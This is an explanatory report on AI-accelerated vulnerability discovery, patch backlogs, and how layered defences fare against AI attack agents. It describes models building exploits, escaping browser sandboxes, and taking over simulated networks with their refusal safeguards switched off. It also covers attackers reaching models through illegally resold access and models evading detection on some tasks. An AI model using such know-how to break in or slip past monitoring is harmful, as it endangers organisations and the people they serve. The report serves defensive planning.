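Before anyone can install a fix, somebody has to check the bug report, then write, test and release the fix. If a project receives 60 valid reports a week and can handle 40, its backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. If the maintainers handle reports in the order they arrive, one that comes in at the end of that year waits 26 weeks.

They could handle serious reports first, so that only minor ones wait, but they have to read a report to learn whether it is serious. If reading takes a quarter of their time, they can repair only 30 flaws a week, and the backlog grows by 30.

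Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to this later work. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding, proving, ranking and fixing flaws. They split the cost of a search into producing suspected flaws (*G*), checking them (*V*), preparing fixes (*R*), and having the maintainers review and release them (*T*). If a search produces *N* suspected flaws and a share *s* are real, then:

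cost per accepted fix = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*)

Suppose a model reports 1,000 suspected flaws at $5 each, and half are real. Checking each one takes an hour, and preparing, reviewing and releasing each fix takes six hours, all at $100 an hour. The total is $5,000 + $100,000 + $300,000, or $810 per fix. If the model's work became free, the cost would fall only to $800, but if it could also do all the checking, the cost would be $600. The example shows why cheaper searches alone do little to speed up repairs. The hours are invented, and costs in a real project depend on how long each step takes. Pesoli and colleagues also have ties to security companies.

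### A pool that refills

A backlog could be temporary. If AI finds the old flaws quickly, reports will eventually fall, and maintainers can catch up. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this with two quantities for each computer system. *U* is the number of undiscovered flaws, and *B* is the backlog of known flaws that nobody has repaired:

d*U*/d*t* = *η* − *kλU* − *χ*

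d*B*/d*t* = *θkλU* − min(*B*, *μ*)

New flaws enter the pool at the rate *η*, and some disappear undiscovered at the rate *χ*, for example when programmers delete old code. People find a share *λ* of the pool in each period, and AI multiplies that share by *k*. A fraction *θ* of the discoveries need repair, and the repair team can handle *μ* in each period. The backlog stays under control in the long run only if, on average, fewer discoveries need repair in each period than the team can handle.

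When the pool stops changing in size, the first equation gives *kλU* = *η* − *χ*. The number of flaws found in each period then depends only on how fast new ones arrive, not on *k*. A better search tool therefore causes a temporary rise in reports, but the long-run workload depends on new code.

For example, suppose a pool holds 1,000 flaws and gains ten a week. People find 1% of the pool, or ten flaws, each week, and the team can repair 20 a week. If AI raises the share found to 5%, 50 reports arrive in the first week, and the weekly number gradually falls back towards ten as the pool shrinks towards 200. The backlog peaks at about 330 after six months, and the team clears it after about a year and a half. But if programmers using AI also add 30 new flaws a week, the team never catches up.

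Faghani also simulated an attack spreading through a network of 260 systems, a few of which had many connections, as a login server would. In the simulation, AI sped up the discovery of flaws eightfold. The risk score in the table rises with the number and importance of the systems that attackers take over.

| Change | Unrepaired flaws per system | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Double the repair capacity | 0.33 | 0.66 |
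| Segmentation (connections 60% weaker) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 |

In these results, doubling the repair capacity lowered the risk much more than segmentation did, and adding segmentation to the doubled capacity helped only a little. This is evidence against Faghani's conclusion that segmentation can reduce the spread of attacks more than faster repair in networks like this.

The model probably undervalues segmentation. Its equations expose every system with unrepaired flaws to direct attack, however well the owner has divided the network, but outsiders usually can't reach a hospital's laboratory computers directly. The comparison between doubling one factor and cutting another by 60% is also arbitrary, and all the data are synthetic. The result is a reason not to treat segmentation as a substitute for repair, but it doesn't show how a hospital should divide its budget.

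### Signs of strain

Anthropic's search of open-source software has produced the largest public example of such a queue. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by May, and progress had become limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic also publishes counts for its own reports to open-source projects, excluding its partners' findings.

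| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week, and maintainers released about 23 fixes a week that Anthropic knew of. The share of reports patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of open reports tripled.

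Some of those open reports need no fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an outside check, and they may include false alarms. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of one set of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity also found that Anthropic's headline count of patched flaws in September was 421, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own records.

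Commercial software shows a similar increase. Microsoft published 172 vulnerabilities in October 2025, according to Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday* (2025), and 622 in July 2026, according to WeLiveSecurity. Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, said at the Black Hat conference in August that flaws awaiting repair were piling up "higher than they've ever been stacked before". *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* (Miller, 2026) reports that Jonathon Ellison of the UK's NCSC blamed years of underinvestment.

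The curl maintainers went without vulnerability reports for the month of July, which showed how much of their time the reports had been taking. Stenberg writes that within days they felt relieved and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no company signed up for support because of it. He would be surprised if attackers had gained from the break, but says nobody knows yet.

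Reports surged again afterwards. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October people must report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help judge reports and check fixes before release. Until now, each set of published fixes has prompted researchers with AI tools to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes.

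The policy gives attackers slightly more time to use minor flaws. Stenberg accepts this because he sees no way to avoid it, and writes, "We aim to not drown." He cannot ignore minor flaws entirely, because someone else can assign them CVE numbers.

### PHP2Shell: a leak without a wave

PHP's maintainers gave big web-hosting companies fixes for PHP2Shell in advance, to protect the largest targets first. But the details leaked, and some attackers had started before the leak. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that these attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

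By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that banks in Japan went offline, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no attempt that had worked. Four days later, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, and still nobody had reported mass exploitation. According to SC Media UK, the security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. Attackers got into decoy servers 35 times, but the researcher who ran them had made them easy to exploit.

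A targeted attack had already succeeded by then, though it became public only on 28 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports findings by the Israeli firm Dream. A suspected China-linked attacker located about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, identified the software version on about 5,000, and selected 240 in four countries with a suitable version. The attacker then took over 25 of them, using PHP2Shell and a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Three of the 25 were in a network affiliated with the US government. Dream found signs that the attacker had used AI to write the tools.

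Whittaker thinks the early fixes for large hosts prevented many break-ins, but that the internet was also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Differences between servers make it harder to attack everybody at once, but they did not stop an attacker who chose one product and built an exploit for it. PHP2Shell is weak evidence that a fast exploit will usually fail to cause a wave of break-ins, because hosts would have had the same few days to fix an easier flaw.

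Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another PHP flaw on 23 November, so people who had quickly installed the October fix had to update again.

### The November outages

Patching in a hurry has its own risks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press covered them in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). The government and the companies said they had no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that they were connected, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

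One outage with an official explanation is weak evidence of a general problem. Still, WeLiveSecurity had warned in the summer that the volume of fixes would leave IT departments with either more unpatched software or untested patches that break things.

Whether to install an update at once or test it first depends on how quickly attackers can use the flaw it fixes. Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of stopping a hospital's systems for a day, and a week of testing would prevent that. Installing it at once causes an average of 0.02 days of downtime. If waiting a week brings a 0.5% chance of a break-in that stops the hospital for 20 days, waiting causes an average of 0.1 days, five times as much. When attackers needed a month to write an exploit, a week of testing added almost no risk.

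### Software nobody can update

Some systems cannot be patched quickly, or at all. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial controls, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets, which may have fixed maintenance periods, software that only the manufacturer can change, or contracts that forbid downtime. A hospital cannot patch its X-ray machine if the manufacturer has closed down. Attackers may then learn how to break into it from each fix for a similar, newer machine.

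Abandoned versions of software have the same problem. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a security firm's study of the attacks, lists the fix for PHP 7.4 to 8.1 only as source code. Somebody has to build that code into a working program, and many website owners don't know how.

Copies of a library inside other products are even harder to update. A large US power company once asked the curl project to upgrade a copy of libcurl, curl's library, that a scanner had flagged as vulnerable on a Windows machine. Stenberg had to refuse because thousands of Windows programs use libcurl and many include their own copy. Only the maker of the program that installed this copy could safely replace it, so the power company first had to find out which program that was.

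The firewalls in the October attack also contained PHP 8.0.30, an abandoned version. Their owners may not have realised they were running PHP. Even when maintainers fix a library within a day, the maker of each product that contains it must then release its own fix, and the product's owner must install it.

### Ways to speed up repair

Automatic updates remove the slowest step for much of the software people use. Firefox downloads fixes automatically and needs only a restart. A web-hosting company can protect all its customers at once, which is why PHP's maintainers went to the largest hosts first. These arrangements protect people who would never read a security notice, and they make a security baseline realistic for installed browsers and hosted websites.

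AI can also increase repair capacity. Anthropic's policy is to include suggested fixes with its reports where it can, and to send reports at a pace maintainers can absorb. Many AI-written fixes fail without careful checking, so the largest gain may come from AI that reproduces flaws and tests repairs. The project in the earlier example has 1,040 reports waiting and receives 60 new ones a week. If its capacity rose from 40 reports a week to 70, it would clear the backlog in two years, and if it rose to 100, in six months.

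Funding maintainers also raises capacity. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May that it had won a grant for a team to improve security across the open-source PHP ecosystem. The grant did not prevent October's emergency, and according to Whittaker, the foundation is still receiving more reports without gaining more contributors. Funding also takes time to help, because a new maintainer has to learn the code before judging a difficult fix.

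None of these measures helps a device that cannot accept an update. Its owner can replace it or cut it off from attackers. If a hospital does neither, the device will remain vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

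## Do layered defences hold against attackers who use AI?

Isolating a device that nobody can update protects it only if the barrier around it holds. Attackers who use AI can test barriers far more persistently than people could without it, and some safeguards work mainly because attackers give up.

### Hard barriers and friction

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues distinguished safeguards that are hard barriers from those that only add friction. A hard barrier makes a step of an attack impossible unless the barrier itself has a flaw, while friction makes the step slow or tedious. They expect friction to become much weaker because AI models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly.

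By that test, a hospital's safeguards might divide like this:

| Safeguard | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backup disk unplugged from the network | Hard barrier | An attacker on the network has nothing to connect to |
| Security key that works only at the real site's address | Hard barrier | A fake login page gets nothing it can use |
| Rule that blocks office computers from the laboratory | Hard barrier | Connections fail unless the rule has a gap |
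| Staff login page at an unpublished address | Friction | An agent can try thousands of addresses |
| Software whose source code is secret | Friction | An agent can examine the program itself |
| Large network that nobody has documented | Friction | An agent can map it |
| Alarm for unusual connections | Neither | It stops nothing unless a person or an automatic rule responds |

Secret source code used to be a serious obstacle for attackers. But Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and then used it to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

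Suppose friction adds 200 hours of dull work to an attack. An expert who charges $100 an hour would need five weeks and $20,000. If an AI agent works at the same speed for $5 an hour, 20 copies could share the work and finish in ten hours for $1,000. The friction would no longer make the attack unprofitable. Unplugging a disk would still stop the agents from reading it, however long they worked.

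Friction still has some value on a network that somebody is watching, because a slower attack gives the watchers more time to notice it.

Hard barriers can fail too. Carlini and colleagues name KASLR as one such barrier. It puts the core of the operating system at an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to write. Mythos Preview got past KASLR on Linux by finding a second flaw that revealed the location. In another case it found that Linux exposed a location by design. A barrier like this forces the attacker to find one more flaw, so it protects better when bug hunters have left fewer to find.

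### Barriers inside software

The evidence from Linux is mixed. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues credit this to the kernel's layered defences. When the model started with an ordinary user's account, however, it got complete control of the machine in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws.

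Linux's outer layers of defence may not hold for much longer. An unreleased Anthropic model has developed an attack that runs code in Linux without the victim clicking anything.

FreeBSD, another operating system, had a 17-year-old flaw that gave anyone on the internet full control of some servers. FreeBSD has protections against this type of flaw, but they did not cover the flawed code. Carlini and colleagues say that, from reading the code, they might have expected the protections to stop an attack. They learned otherwise only because the model built a working exploit. A hospital could make the same mistake if its rule for separating the laboratory omitted one old server, so it should test its barriers as well as list them.

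Browsers rely heavily on layers. In one experiment, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, where Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The experiment ran without the browser's sandbox. In the real browser, an attacker using any of these exploits would still have been confined to the sandbox and would have needed another flaw to get out.

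Mozilla has direct evidence that one of Firefox's inner layers works. Firefox handles websites in confined processes and keeps its most powerful functions in a separate, privileged process. Security researchers had escaped from the confined processes several times by tampering with templates that the privileged process uses to create objects. Instead of repairing each case separately, Mozilla locked the templates so that nothing could change them. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed because of the lock.

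The test conditions favoured the attacker, since Mozilla let the models assume they had already taken over a confined process. But Mozilla does not say how many attempts it saw, and the lock closes only one route. Mozilla published 12 of the bugs found in the same searches, and several are other ways out of the sandbox. One used a gap in the checks of a second, inner sandbox that Firefox uses for third-party code. Human researchers reported more escapes in July, August and September.

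Attackers can also combine such failures. Mythos Preview wrote a web browser exploit that combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another case, Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to build a web page that let an attacker alter the core of any visitor's operating system. All of these exploits worked with the systems' normal protections switched on.

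### Attacks on whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built simulated networks to see whether a model can carry out an entire attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

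OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish AISI's 32-step attack test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had failed.

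The institute had planted a route through The Last Ones and defended the network weakly. Its next major test, Zero Energy, was harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. The NCSC advised on Zero Energy, and experts reviewed the design.

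| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
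| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier tests.

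Zero Energy is only one network, so 23 successes are better evidence of how reliably the models can repeat an attack than of how many companies they could break into. It is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in and no staff to deceive, but also less to search.

The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists, so most criminals would have to get around the safeguards or wait for an equally capable open-weight model. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on hacking tasks, and it has since measured a smaller gap. It cautions that this does not show whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability.

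A setup error also gave the models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after breaking into one part of the company. The test is therefore weak evidence about the outer layer. The institute plans to test attacks from outside and from inside separately.

Criminals can buy such a starting point. An ordinary stolen account typically costs about $700, according to Verizon, so with $168 for the model, an attack would cost $868. The attack would be profitable in the earlier example, where a one-in-ten chance of getting $20,000 from a dental practice was worth $2,000. This estimate is rough, because a stolen account is not the same as the access the models had, and the model's price assumes its safeguards are off.

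### When nobody responds

The most important limit on these results is that nobody was defending the networks. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team to notice the attack and respond. The Last Ones did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alarms. The models could fail any number of times, which makes any layered defence much weaker.

Even so, the results show that good preventive layers by themselves only delay attacks by the best current models, perhaps by just a few hours. If an attacker as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run started at midnight, it would finish by about 5:20, before most offices open. An organisation that relies on staff to read alarms in the morning would learn about the attack too late.

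It is harder to say what would happen on a network with people monitoring it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, offers an indirect clue. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at most kinds of attack. Its average success rate was 59% on realistic attack scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. On hard-rated tasks that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware, it was 39%, compared with 17% for Sol. But both models succeeded only about half the time on tasks that involve avoiding detection.

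If that pattern holds, models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, so detection is losing less of its value than friction. An attacker who stays hidden half the time is still dangerous, but these were short, separate tasks, and in a long attack the model must avoid notice repeatedly. If each of five steps carried an independent 50% chance of discovery, only about 3% of attacks would reach the end unnoticed. In practice the steps would not be independent, because a method that evades the monitoring software once will probably evade it again.

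Neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest tasks, which it calls "Elite", so the newest models still could not break into some targets in the time they had.

Carlini and colleagues advise organisations to speed up their response to alarms by letting AI models do much of the technical work, such as sorting alarms, choosing which ones a person must see, and searching for intruders during an investigation. They argue that most response teams cannot hire enough people to keep up with the expected attacks. An automatic rule that disconnects a suspicious computer is faster still, but it will sometimes cut off a nurse who is doing something unusual for a good reason. A hospital might let the rule act immediately on office computers but require a person's approval for machines that treat patients.

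### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attackers have begun to use AI agents too, mostly against organisations that lacked basic protection. On 3 November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Horne said this was because AI could find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, not because it had invented new kinds of attack. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in flaws that software makers were fixing.

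Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes attackers using AI agent programs designed for companies to test their own security. They ran them on cheap open models or on commercial models, using access that resellers sold illegally. Artex, the program that attracted most attention, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

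The two statements can both be true because the first concerned the large number of newly discovered flaws, while the second concerned attacks that used old ones. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC also said good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

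That is encouraging, but it covers only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so it would miss an intruder who used an unknown flaw and left no trace. Attackers with cheap tools also tend to pick easy victims. The statement is therefore good evidence that ordinary layers stop attackers who will move on to someone else, but weak evidence that they would stop a determined attacker with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

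Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. PHP2Shell is unlikely to be the cause, because the first known attempts to exploit it came on 17 October.

Breach reports have risen, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but AI's role in the rise is a judgement because the reports rarely include what software the attacker used. One break-in at a supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports. The NCSC's evidence about AI is stronger because the agency identified the kind of tools the attackers had used, but it gave no count comparable with Japan's.

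On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026). A month earlier, NCSC's *Cyber chief* had said to expect AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. The FBI's warning concerns attempts, which do not mean that the targets' defences failed.

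Attackers' aims have probably changed less than their methods. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change fundamentally what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make their attacks faster, more efficient and larger in scale. A ransomware gang still wants money, so the layers that limit what it can encrypt or steal are as relevant as before.

### What officials tell organisations to do first

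After the April test, AISI recommended the familiar basics of regular security updates, strong access controls, secure settings and thorough logging. It also referred organisations to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protecting against common attacks.

The December advice was more urgent. On the day the institute published the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their risk. KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, says the advice tells IT teams to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours.

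Defenders have good reasons to reduce exposure first. Closing a service that nobody needs is a hard barrier, and it works at night when nobody is watching. It also makes fast patching more realistic. If a hospital has 40 systems facing the internet and each needs one urgent fix a month, its staff must make 40 urgent fixes a month. Closing 25 of those systems reduces that to 15.

AI can turn a fix into an exploit so quickly that the hospital may need to install fixes within hours, but this leaves little time to test them. The hospital can therefore set different deadlines for different systems. It should update those that outsiders can reach almost immediately, because attackers will try new exploits there first. Computers deep inside the network can wait for a day or two of testing if other barriers protect them.

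A small organisation should favour safeguards that work without constant monitoring. The dental practice cannot monitor alarms overnight, but it can turn on automatic updates, close remote access it doesn't use, give its staff security keys and unplug its backup disk after each copy. Most of these steps cost little, and they address the weaknesses that the NCSC saw attackers exploit in the autumn. The practice can also move its records to a hosting company that has staff monitoring for attacks, though it then depends on that company's defences as well as its own.

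A large organisation needs the same basics, plus the ability to notice an intruder and cut them off within hours, at any time of the week. It will always have something open to the internet, it has more accounts for criminals to steal, and it is more likely to attract an attacker who keeps trying after a first failure. The Zero Energy results suggest that such an attacker may get through good preventive layers in a night.

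A large hospital could test whether it has that ability by giving an AI agent an ordinary office computer late on a Friday, with permission and with someone ready to stop it. Only the test's supervisors would know. The hospital would learn how far the agent gets and how long it takes before anyone disconnects the computer.
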